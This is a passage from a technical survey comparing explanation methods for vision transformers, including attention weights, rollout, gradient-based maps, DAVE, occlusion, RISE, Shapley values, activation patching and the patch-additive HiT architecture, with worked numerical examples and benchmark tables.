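where *a* is the new model and *b* the original, TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ how strongly training rewards that difference. On IMDb, one such adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original, with attention weights at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original ones. The maximum is about 0.69. Very different weights can therefore come from a properly trained model, which supports Jain and Wallace, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the search over single texts had greatly exaggerated how easy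 this is.

Their other test supports the defence. They imposed the attention weights from a trained model on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
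| Weights it learns itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. The exception was anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original and the data are heavily skewed towards one class. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter for the task. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than faithfulness, which requires the weights to describe what the original network did with the words. The test shows only that a different network can use the weights. The adversary illustrates the difference, because it predicts as well as the original while its weights are nearly useless as a guide.

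How much of this applies to images is uncertain. None of the three 2019 papers tested an image classifier. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get them to produce different attention, so the freedom to change the weights may depend on the task. The arithmetic of values and weights does apply to images, since it holds for any attention layer.

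### Tests of sign and size

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the most attended input counts against the prediction. Their test finds the input $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and computes the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \text{ without } x^*)_{\hat y}$$

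If the score is positive but removing the input raises the confidence, $\Delta C$ is negative and the explanation has the wrong sign, which the test counts as a violation. Patch A, with its −0.5, would be a violation because removing it raises the logit for "cow". To limit the effect of any one removal method, Liu and colleagues averaged over three: cutting the input out of the sequence, setting the attention it receives to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

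Liu and colleagues covered six tasks and nine datasets. In their transformers, which answered questions about photographs, raw attention had the wrong sign in 45% of cases, compared with 47% for random scores. Neither rollout (43%) nor multiplying the weights by the length of the value vector (42%) helped much. A method that combines attention with gradients in all layers reduced the rate to 21%. Simpler models with a single attention layer did better, at 31% for raw attention and 7% for attention multiplied by its gradient. When they added more nonlinear layers to these simpler models, wrong signs became more frequent for almost every method.

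The paper attributes raw attention's poor result to its weights never being negative, but its own ablation suggests that this is only part of the reason. On the VQA 2.0 dataset, multiplying the weights by only the sign of the gradient lowered the violation rate from 40% to 27%. Multiplying by only the gradient's size lowered it to 25%, even though the scores remained positive, and multiplying by the full gradient lowered it to 6%. On the other two datasets in the ablation, size alone also did at least as well as sign alone. Size presumably helps because it stops an input with a large weight but little influence from ranking highest.

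The usual erasure metrics can miss such errors. When Liu and colleagues removed inputs cumulatively on the same transformers, raw attention did better than attention multiplied by its gradient (an area of 0.477 against 0.538, where lower is better), even though its violation rate was much higher (45% against 29%). The violation test is limited because it treats a positive weight as a claim of support, which someone who uses attention only to describe routing does not make. It also checks only the top input, and Liu and colleagues did not run it on a ViT that classifies images.

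The study of SaCo by Wu and colleagues did, and it contains the best evidence in favour of attention. SaCo divides the pixels by rank into *K* groups of equal size, usually ten, and adds up the scores in each group to get $s(G_i)$. It then replaces one group at a time with the mean value of the image and records the drop in confidence. For every pair of groups, the one with the higher score should cause at least as large a drop. If it does, the difference in score counts in favour of the map, and if not, against it:

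$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,\big(s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big)}{\sum_{i<j}\big|s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big|}$$

For example, three groups might have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them might lower the confidence by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The two pairs that include the top group are in the right order, so their score differences, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. The remaining pair is in the wrong order, so its difference of 0.2 is subtracted, which gives $F = (0.3+0.5-0.2)/1.0 = 0.6$. A perfect order gives 1, and random scores give 0 on average. Because SaCo uses these differences, it accounts for the size of the scores, unlike insertion and deletion.

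The table shows part of the results on ImageNet, averaged over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with gradients, all layers (Transformer-MM) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

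With ten groups, even raw attention does slightly better than integrated gradients, and rollout does clearly better, as it did on FunnyBirds. So attention in a vision transformer isn't arbitrary and is clearly related to which regions matter. To find out why some methods do better, Wu and colleagues tested the effects of adding gradients and more layers separately. Using all layers raised the score from 0.18 to 0.25, using gradients in the last layer alone raised it from 0.18 to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46.

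This supports maps made with attention more than attention weights themselves. The larger gain comes from the gradient, which adds some of what the weights lack because it depends on the class and can be negative. Raw attention alone scores 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and with 20 groups it goes from leading integrated gradients to trailing them. The worry about unnatural images applies here too, although filling a tenth of the image with a flat colour probably disturbs the model less than removing most of the image.

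### Filtering and stabilising attention

More recent work tries to get better maps out of attention by removing noise. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, modify rollout because averaging the heads can bury a strong signal from one of them under flat ones. Their method, RFEM, works as follows:

1. For each head separately, add the identity matrix to its attention matrix in every layer and multiply across the layers.
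2. Compute the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the resulting values, and keep only those of at least $\mu_h + K\sigma_h$, setting these to one and the rest to zero.
3. Add up the filtered maps, weighting each head by its largest value before filtering.

The constant *K* sets how unusual a value must be to count as informative. A second version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention by its gradient for a chosen class before these steps.

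RFEM's gain over rollout is modest. On photographs of Mexican buildings, RFEM raised the insertion area from 0.848 to 0.867 and lowered the deletion area from 0.345 to 0.323. On SALICON, which has more crowded scenes, the two methods were practically equal, at 0.518 and 0.517 for insertion. On 5,000 ImageNet images, using a measure that compares removing pixels in both orders, RFEM scored 8.05, RFEM-Class 8.33, and AttnLRP, which passes the class score back through the layers, 8.69. Random maps scored 0.02. RFEM takes about 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP, which matters when screening many images.

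Ayyar and colleagues also compared the maps with human gaze and found a correlation of 0.45 for RFEM on the buildings, against 0.41 for rollout. They consider agreement with people a goal in its own right, and for some users it may be. But it is weak evidence about the model, because a map can look plausible to people without showing what the model used.

The filter itself is also questionable. Multiplying head by head links, say, the third head in one layer to the third head in the next, but heads with the same number have no special connection, because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. The filter also keeps values that are rare and large, and attention on artefact tokens largely fits that description. In a model without registers, the filter might keep the bright spots in the sky and delete the fainter signal from the cow. Filtering the weights, by whatever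 method, also leaves patch A with a weight of 0.8 and patch B with 0.2.

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a slight change to an image can also move a ViT's attention to the wrong region. It defines a faithful ViT partly as one whose *k* most attended patches stay largely the same under any small enough change. If 12 of the top 20 patches are the same before and after the change, the overlap is 0.6. The prediction must also stay nearly the same. To achieve both, the method adds random noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model before the image reaches the classifier.

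Stability is useful to anyone who has to rely on a map, but it is a doubtful criterion of faithfulness. If a small change to the image alters the model's computation, a faithful map should change too. A map that always marks the centre of the image is perfectly stable but explains nothing. Hu and colleagues assume that the size of an entry in the attention vector indicates the importance of its patch. The earlier experiments call this assumption into question, and it could be false even if the entries stay in the same order.

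### What attention can support

Attention weights record one step of the computation exactly. If the class token gives a position a weight of 0.8 in some head of the last block, then 80% of that head's weighted average comes from the token at that position. Such weights can help show, for example, whether a head attends to registers or whether the class token collects information early or late. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as a form of partial transparency, which seems about right, though the transparent part is small. Claims about the original patches are weaker because they need something like rollout to undo the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, and rollout relies on assumptions about what the value matrices and MLPs do.

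Attention can suggest which image regions to test for importance. Someone auditing a chest X-ray model could use rollout to find images where attention concentrates around a drain tube, then erase the tube to see whether the diagnosis changes. The evidence would come from the erasure test. The attention map alone would not show that the model diagnosed the disease because of the tube, or that the tube supported this diagnosis rather than another.

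A patch cannot affect the class token if every other token gives it a weight of exactly zero in every head and layer. An ordinary softmax never produces an exact zero, and a small weight on a large value vector can still matter, so a dark area on a standard attention map does not prove that the model ignored it. Jain and Wallace therefore point to hard attention, which selects a few inputs and gives the rest no weight, as a more promising basis for explanation. In a vision transformer, this selection would have to happen before the patches mix, because a token selected later may already contain information from rejected patches.

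## What do gradient and perturbation methods measure?

Gradient and perturbation methods measure how the score of a chosen class changes when the input changes, so the map for "cow" can differ from the map for "sheep". A gradient is the score's rate of change for a vanishingly small change in the input, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. A perturbation method must run the network again for each change it makes to the image.

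### Gradients with respect to pixels and tokens

Let $F_c(x)$ be the score of class *c* for image *x*, and let $x'$ be a baseline, such as a black image. The plain gradient, input × gradient and integrated gradients give pixel *i* the scores

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad x_i\,\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i}, \qquad (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

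The plain gradient measures sensitivity, and input × gradient equals the contribution if the model is linear. Integrated gradients averages the gradients as the input changes gradually from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. Its scores add up to $F_c(x)-F_c(x')$, the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline.

The averaging matters when the score has saturated. Suppose that two patches supply 1.2 and 0.8 units of evidence and that the score is their total, capped at 1. The total is 2, so a small change to either patch has no effect. Both gradients are zero, and so are both products of input and gradient, although the two patches together raised the score from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zero evidence, integrated gradients finds a gradient of 1 on the first half of the path, before the total reaches the cap, and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, which gives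 the patches

$$1.2\times0.5 = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times0.5 = 0.4$$

Like input × gradient, the method assigns zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, a cow's black markings therefore receive none, even if the model relies on them.

Grad-CAM uses features from inside the network instead of pixels. If $A^k_j$ is the value of feature *k* at position *j*, and there are *Z* positions, the map is

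$$M_j = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac1Z\sum_j \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_j}$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Grad-CAM's designers had convolutional networks in mind. Many of these average the final features over the whole image before a linear classifier, so a feature's gradient is the same at every position and taking its mean loses nothing.

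In a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's features are the entries of the patch tokens. The classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last block have no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the tokens that enter that block. The gradient there varies between patches because the class token attends to some more than others, but Grad-CAM averages it over all patches. Suppose two patches both have the value 1 for the only relevant feature, and the class token gives them fixed attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Their contributions to the score are 0.9 and 0.1, and so are their gradients. Grad-CAM uses the mean gradient, 0.5, for both patches and marks them as equally important.

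### Gradients that weight attention

The gradient can also measure how much each patch adds to the logit per unit of attention weight, which the weight alone does not show. In the head from the previous section, patch A had a weight of 0.8 and added 0.1 to the logit per unit of weight, while patch B had a weight of 0.2 and added 2.0 per unit. The gradients of the logit with respect to the two weights are therefore 0.1 and 2.0. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the patches' exact contributions to the logit, 0.08 and 0.40.

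Chefer, Gur and Wolf built a family of methods on this product. The simplest version, known as TransMM or Transformer-MM, changes the matrix that attention rollout multiplies across the layers to

$$\hat A^{(l)} = I + \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\odot A^{(l,h)}\big)^+$$

Here $\nabla A^{(l,h)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights of head *h* in layer *l*, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. An earlier version replaces the attention weights in this product with relevance scores passed back through the network from the class score. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) counts TransMM among the strongest attribution methods for ViTs. It also reports that a variant using features from sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express a token as a few active features) raised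 TransMM's SaCo score by 10.5% to 34.8%.

The product equals the contribution only where the rest of the computation is linear in the attention weights. For an earlier layer, more softmaxes and MLPs come before the logit, so the gradient is a local approximation, and saturation can make it vanish. Setting negative entries to zero also discards evidence against a class. If A's value vector subtracted 0.5 per unit of weight, A's score would be 0 instead of −0.40.

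LeGrad, a method by Bousselham and colleagues, takes the gradient with respect to the attention maps, without multiplying it by the attention weights, and sums the results over the layers. In the example, it would give A 0.1 and B 2.0, so B's value would be 20 times A's, although B's contribution is only 5 times A's. LeGrad measures a form of sensitivity, which is how much the score would rise if a head attended slightly more to a patch.

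How well gradient-weighted attention works seems to depend on the model. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) compared a gradient-weighted method by Chefer and colleagues with plain rollout on 800 ImageNet photographs balanced by class. On ViT-B, the gradient-weighted method did better in both erasure tests, with an insertion area of 0.703 against 0.654 (higher is better) and a deletion area of 0.309 against 0.397 (lower is better). On the larger ViT-L, it did worse in both, with an insertion area of 0.632 against 0.694 and a deletion area of 0.609 against 0.564. Jo and colleagues' own method multiplies each attention weight by the Grad-CAM scores of both tokens involved before the rollout. It beat both other methods on ViT-L, with an insertion area of 0.798 and a deletion area of 0.398, but did worse than plain rollout on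 ViT-T, the smallest model.

### DAVE

Pixel-level gradients of a vision transformer tend to look noisy and show the outline of the patch grid. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the noise to a term in the gradient that they consider irrelevant to the question. They write each layer as an operator that depends on the input, applied to that same input, plus a constant bias:

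$$F(X) = L(X)(X) + B$$

In attention, for example, the attention matrix depends on the tokens, but once it is fixed the layer only takes weighted sums of them. The product rule then splits the derivative into two parts:

$$D_XF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

The first part is what the layer did to this input, and the second, which DAVE discards, is how the operator would change if the input changed.

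An activation function shows the difference on a single number. Swish multiplies its input by a gate, $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $x=-2$ the gate is 0.119, so the output is −0.238. The full derivative is

$$\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma'(x) = 0.119 - 0.210 = -0.091$$

and input × gradient is $(-2)\times(-0.091) = +0.18$, which has the wrong sign. Keeping only the gate gives $(-2)\times0.119 = -0.238$, the actual output.

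To do this for a whole network, Wróbel and colleagues run the forward pass normally but block the gradient through the attention matrices, the normalisation statistics and the gates. One backward pass then gives the product of all the layers' operators as a single matrix, which is valid only for this image. Multiplying it by the pixels gives a map that accounts for all of the logit except the contribution of the biases, which can't be assigned to any pixel.

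This map still contains grid-like patterns, which come from the patch embedding and from attention routing. DAVE removes them by moving the image:

1. Flip the image horizontally with a probability of one half, rotate it by up to 20° and shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height, adding random noise as well.
2. Compute the effective transformation for the altered image.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the result.
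4. Average over 50 such samples and multiply by the original pixels.

The cow moves with the image, but the patch grid stays fixed. After step 3, evidence from the cow lines up across samples, while the grid patterns land in different places and largely cancel out. The noise makes other unstable detail vary between samples, so that detail largely cancels out too.

Wróbel and colleagues evaluated DAVE mainly by localisation. The table gives the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct tile of a four-image grid (25% by chance) and the share that falls inside the object's bounding box in single photographs.

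| Method | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT-III-B | Box, ViT-B | Box, DeiT-III-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7% | 30.0% | 55.3% | 67.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9% | 31.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| LeGrad | 47.7% | 34.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% |
| Chefer LRP | 55.0% | 52.3% | 80.8% | 81.9% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 53.8% | 60.8% | 77.7% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 65.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

DAVE's gain on the grid is large for DeiT-III but under two points for ViT-B. On bounding boxes, two older methods beat DAVE for ViT-B. In a deletion test that removed the least important pixels first, the class probability fell least with DAVE. DAVE also improved on the built-in maps of B-cos transformers, from 79.7% to 84.0% on the grid.

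These results make DAVE a good way to find the object, but its averaging makes it less clear that the map describes a particular prediction. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they vary little between images and so explain little about any one image. The final map describes the network's average behaviour on 50 altered versions of a photograph, half of them mirrored. Without the averaging, the map would be closer to the network's actual computation on that photograph but harder to read.

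Results from a different gradient correction support the explanation that nonlinear layers cause the problem. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) corrects the gradients of these layers after training. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on a version of input × gradient that combines several layers. On ViT-L/16, the method's insertion area was 5.5 points below its deletion area without the correction, which is a very poor result, and 19.2 points above it with the correction.

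### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods need no gradients, only the model's output. Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the image and records how far the probability of the class falls at each place. RISE hides random regions, using thousands of masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ that are 1 where the image stays visible and 0 elsewhere, and averages the masks in proportion to the score each one leaves:

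$$M_{\text{RISE}} = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}F_c(x\odot M_n)\,M_n$$

LIME also hides random combinations of regions, but then fits a linear model to predict the score based on which regions were visible, and uses the model's coefficients as the map.

These methods can disagree widely when two patches carry the same evidence. Suppose the score for "cow" is 0.6 with either patch alone, 0.7 with both, and 0 with neither. Occlusion removes one patch from the full image and measures the drop in score, so each patch seems to be worth only 0.1, and the two add up to 0.2 out of 0.7. Adding one patch to an empty image makes each worth 0.6, for a total of 1.2.

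Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of cooperation, take the average over every order in which the patches could arrive. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the set of patches *S* visible, and there are *N* patches in all, the Shapley value of patch *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here each patch arrives first half the time, adding 0.6, and second half the time, adding 0.1. Its Shapley value is therefore

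$$\tfrac12(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.35$$

and the two values add up to exactly 0.7. LIME would also give 0.35 if it weighted the four combinations equally. But it usually gives more weight to images that resemble the original, and the more it does so, the closer its coefficient comes to 0.1. With RISE, if each patch is visible half the time, the two patches score 0.65. A third patch that has no effect on the model scores 0.475, because the average score across all masks is 0.475. A raw RISE value therefore means little except in comparison with other patches.

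Shapley values add up correctly, but they are not necessarily the contributions that the network computed. In the first section, a hidden unit produced 0.2 only when cow and grass were both present, and nothing in the network determined how to divide it between them. Shapley values give each patch 0.1 because they treat all orders of adding the patches as equally relevant. This convention is reasonable, but it hides the interaction. Two independent patches that contribute 0.35 each would have the same Shapley values as the redundant pair, although deleting one of them would lower the output by 0.35 instead of 0.1. For the redundant pair, the 0.1 drop from deletion is the relevant number for judging whether the model would still recognise the cow with one patch missing.

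The main practical obstacle is the number of model evaluations. For an image of 196 patches:

| Method | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 197 |
| RISE | usually thousands |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 19,600 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$ |

Exact values are therefore infeasible to compute, and sampled estimates have random error, particularly for patches whose effect depends strongly on which other patches are visible.

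Dropping a patch's token before a transformer's first block, while the other tokens keep their original position embeddings, avoids unnatural fills. Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), by Englebert and colleagues, scores patches this way using many sampled subsets of tokens.

Dropping a patch's token removes its information and also increases the attention weights on the remaining patches, because each row of weights must still sum to one. If a head's weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first patch would double the others to 0.6 and 0.4, assuming their matching scores stay the same. Replacing the patch with a black one would instead leave it a share of the attention. The measured effect of dropping a token therefore combines the lost information with the stronger influence of the other patches. An ordinary ViT also has not been trained on incomplete sequences.

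### Transplanting activations

Izadi and colleagues argue that hiding pixels interferes too early. Deletion underrates redundant patches, as in the example, while a lone patch on an empty background has lost the context that gave it its meaning. Their method, Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP), leaves the photograph intact and intervenes on the tokens inside the network. It uses neither attention weights nor gradients as scores. "Activation patching" means replacing some of a network's internal values with values from another input, and the name has nothing to do with image patches. CAAP works as follows:

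1. Run the network on the photograph and on a plain white image, and store the tokens of every layer.
2. Choose a patch. In the white image's run, replace the tokens of that patch and its immediate neighbours, a 3 × 3 block, with those from the photograph. Do this in each layer up to two thirds of the network's depth.
3. Let the class token continue through the network, and record the score of the target class as the patch's importance.
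4. Repeat for every patch.

Stopping two thirds of the way through the layers is a compromise that lets a token gather evidence from the rest of the cow before it takes in much of the pasture. Izadi and colleagues found that in CLIP-L/14, a ViT trained on images with captions, patches of an object attend increasingly to one another up to the middle layers, after which attention to the background grows. CAAP also needed the 3 × 3 block because single tokens carried too little information to change the score. To save time, it processes all patches in one pass, giving each patch a separate class token that can attend only to that patch's block and the white image's tokens.

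The next table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percentage points, from Izadi and colleagues' tests on ImageNet.

| Method | How it computes the map | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT-III-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | transplants tokens into a blank image | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| LibraGrad | input × gradient with corrected gradients | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
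| ViT-CX | masks the image with patterns from the patch embeddings | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| Grad-CAM | weights tokens by the average gradient | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| RISE | hides random regions | 16.3 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 12.8 |
| Metric-driven attribution | searches for the order with the best test score | 5.1 | 23.7 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Attention rollout | multiplies attention matrices | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |

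CAAP leads by eight to eleven points on three of the four models and comes second to LibraGrad on DeiT-III, which is good evidence that it ranks patches well. It measures whether a block of tokens is sufficient for the class, so in the redundant example it would score each patch at close to 0.6. Its scores need not sum to any particular value.

The intervention shows that the tokens caused the score, but not that the pixels at their position did. By the middle of the network, a token at the edge of the field may already carry information from the cow, and CAAP would then attribute the cow's effect to the field. Artefact tokens are an obvious risk because they are in empty background and hold information about the whole image. Izadi and colleagues treat mixing within an object as an advantage, and it does help locate the object. But this mixing, like the overlap between neighbouring 3 × 3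 blocks, makes it harder to tell which pixels the model used.

### Optimising the test score

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, search directly for the map with the best insertion and deletion scores. They first take a blurred image and restore one patch at a time, always choosing the patch that most raises the probability of the class, until that probability reaches 0.9. This took 48 of the 196 patches on average on ViT-B/16. They then add the remaining patches to a black image, choosing at each step the patch that leaves the probability lowest, and rank patches added later as more important within this group. Finally, they keep the resulting order and choose the sizes of the scores so that the cumulative attribution follows the rise in the model's confidence as closely as possible.

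To limit the search, Walker and colleagues try only 28 candidates at each step, taken from an existing map that combines attention and gradients. Each map still takes roughly 5,000 evaluations and an average of 13.3 seconds. On the same ViT-B/16, the method had an insertion area of 0.856, against 0.761 for TIS, the best competitor. Its deletion area was worse (0.232 against 0.196), but its insertion area minus its deletion area was still higher (0.624 against 0.565).

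The insertion score is no longer independent evidence for the map, because the method used that score to select the patches. Walker and colleagues reply that their maps also do best on tests they did not optimise for. One of these removes pixels and records the model's accuracy instead of its confidence. This is so similar to deletion that success is hardly surprising. Another compares the maps with outlines of the objects, where the method reached a mean average precision of 0.796 against 0.758 for the next best. But agreement with outlines measures plausibility, and Walker and colleagues used results on this same test to choose the setting that controls how far the map spreads.

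In tests by Izadi and colleagues, metric-driven attribution came third of eleven methods on DINOv2-L/14 but ninth on ViT-L/16, where its insertion area was 62%, well below the 72% of RISE. They don't explain the discrepancy, and differences in models or implementation may be responsible. But an order tuned to one blur and one network could easily lose its advantage when the details of the test change. *FocusViT* has a milder form of this problem, since it uses a faithfulness test to decide how to combine gradient-weighted attention from different layers.

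The search finds a small set of patches that is enough to restore the model's confidence in a blurred image. An auditor who finds that a few patches of grass are enough for "cow" has learned something definite about the model. The auditor would need a different kind of test to find out whether the map also describes the prediction on the intact photograph.

### Do rankings carry over to other architectures?

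Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark of August 2026 compares 13 methods on eight networks under one protocol. Two of the networks are the convolutional ResNet-50 and the standard ViT-B/16. Of the other six, Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, PVT-v2 computes attention over a coarser set of keys and values, MaxViT-S alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid, MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention, and two sizes of EfficientViT replace softmax attention with a linear form that needs less compute. Rollout and AttnLRP run only on ViT-B/16, because the other networks have no class token or use kinds of attention for which AttnLRP has no rules.

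The table gives pointing-game scores, for which random points score 0.61, and the time per image averaged over the networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 480 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 21 |
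| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 24 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 670 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1,488 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11,011 |

How attribution methods rank on one network only weakly predicts how they rank on another. The average correlation between the networks' rankings is 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is only 0.17. Integrated gradients scores far above chance on ResNet-50 but close to chance on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM ranks at or near the top on the first three networks in the table and last on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads features so evenly across the image that Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place.

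Grad-CAM++, a variant meant to improve on Grad-CAM, performs below chance on ViT-B/16. It weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that the denominator can come close to zero when attention connects every patch to every other. This also makes its maps unstable. Small changes to the image altered them far more on ViT-B/16 than on Swin-B, where Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were equally stable.

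The exact scores deserve some caution. On five of the eight networks, 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores are multiples of 0.02, as one would expect from 50 images rather than the 1,000 that the benchmark describes. If only 50 were used, many of the smaller gaps between scores could be due to chance. The timings are also rough, since they show SmoothGrad running faster than the plain gradient, which SmoothGrad has to compute several times. Plain Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues repeated the measurement on fewer images with a different implementation. The image sample and the implementation can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

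Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for vision transformers without linear attention. This is sound advice for locating the main object in a photograph, but more doubtful for explaining why the model chose one class over another, because on Hesse and colleagues' cartoon birds, Grad-CAM did no better than chance at identifying which parts supported which species in a ViT.

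### Models that are already trained

All these methods work on a model that has already been trained. An auditor can compute DAVE or CAAP maps for a chest X-ray classifier without retraining it, and can run occlusion or RISE with access only to its outputs. The classifier's weights don't change, so it keeps its accuracy, and the auditor can compare several maps of the same prediction or switch to a better method when one appears. Developers have to build and train a network specifically to produce its own map, which may lower its accuracy, and that map cannot explain the decisions of a model that a hospital is already using.

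## How can a transformer compute its prediction as a sum over patches?

If a network computes a class score as a sum with one term per patch, those terms already form an attribution map. Convolutional networks used this design before transformers did. In BagNet (2019), Brendel and Bethge restricted each feature to a small square of the image, 33 pixels wide in the largest version. A linear classifier turns the features of each square into class scores, and the network averages these scores over all squares to get the logits. If four squares score 8, 2, −1 and 3 for "cow", the logit is 3, and the squares contribute 2, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75.

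BagNet gives every patch the same weight, so it cannot give a cow more weight than the sky. The Hindered Transformer (HiT) keeps attention, which sets the weights separately for each image, but still computes its prediction as a sum over patches. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the result as a linear combination of patch-level information.

### Splitting attention by patch

Attention already supplies most of what such a sum needs. Let the class token be the only query, and let the patch tokens supply the keys and values. Head *h* then outputs

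$$o^h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^h\, x^iW_V^h$$

which is one vector per patch, multiplied by that patch's attention weight.

Joining the heads does not spoil this. The Base model places the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, 64 numbers from each, and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by an output matrix $W_O$. The first 64 rows of that matrix act only on the first head's output, the next 64 rows only on the second head's, and so on. Cutting the matrix into 12 strips $W_O^h$ therefore gives the same result:

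$$[\,o^1, \dots, o^H\,]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} o^hW_O^h = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^h\,x^iW_V^hW_O^h\Big)$$

The expression in large brackets is the vector that the token at position *i* adds to the class token in this layer.

In an ordinary ViT these vectors don't belong to single patches, because earlier attention layers have already mixed other patches into $x^i$. HiT avoids this by having no attention between patches. A patch token passes only through MLPs, which treat each token separately, so it depends only on its own pixels and position embedding, however nonlinear the MLPs are. In the first section, cow and grass both fed one hidden unit, and it was unclear how to divide the credit for its output of 0.2 between them. In HiT, all of such a unit's input comes from one patch, so the credit doesn't have to be divided.

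An ordinary ViT applies an MLP to the class token. The class token collects vectors from all the patches, so a hidden unit in this MLP would again combine information from the cow and grass patches. HiT therefore leaves this MLP out as well, and only attention updates the class token.

### The HiT block

The two changes give a block with as many lines as the standard one:

| Step | Standard block | HiT block |
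|---|---|---|
| Attention | $x'_l = x_l + \text{MHA}(x_l)$, for all tokens | $x^0_{l+1} = x^0_l + \text{MHA}(x^0_l,\, x^{1\dots N}_l)$, for the class token only |
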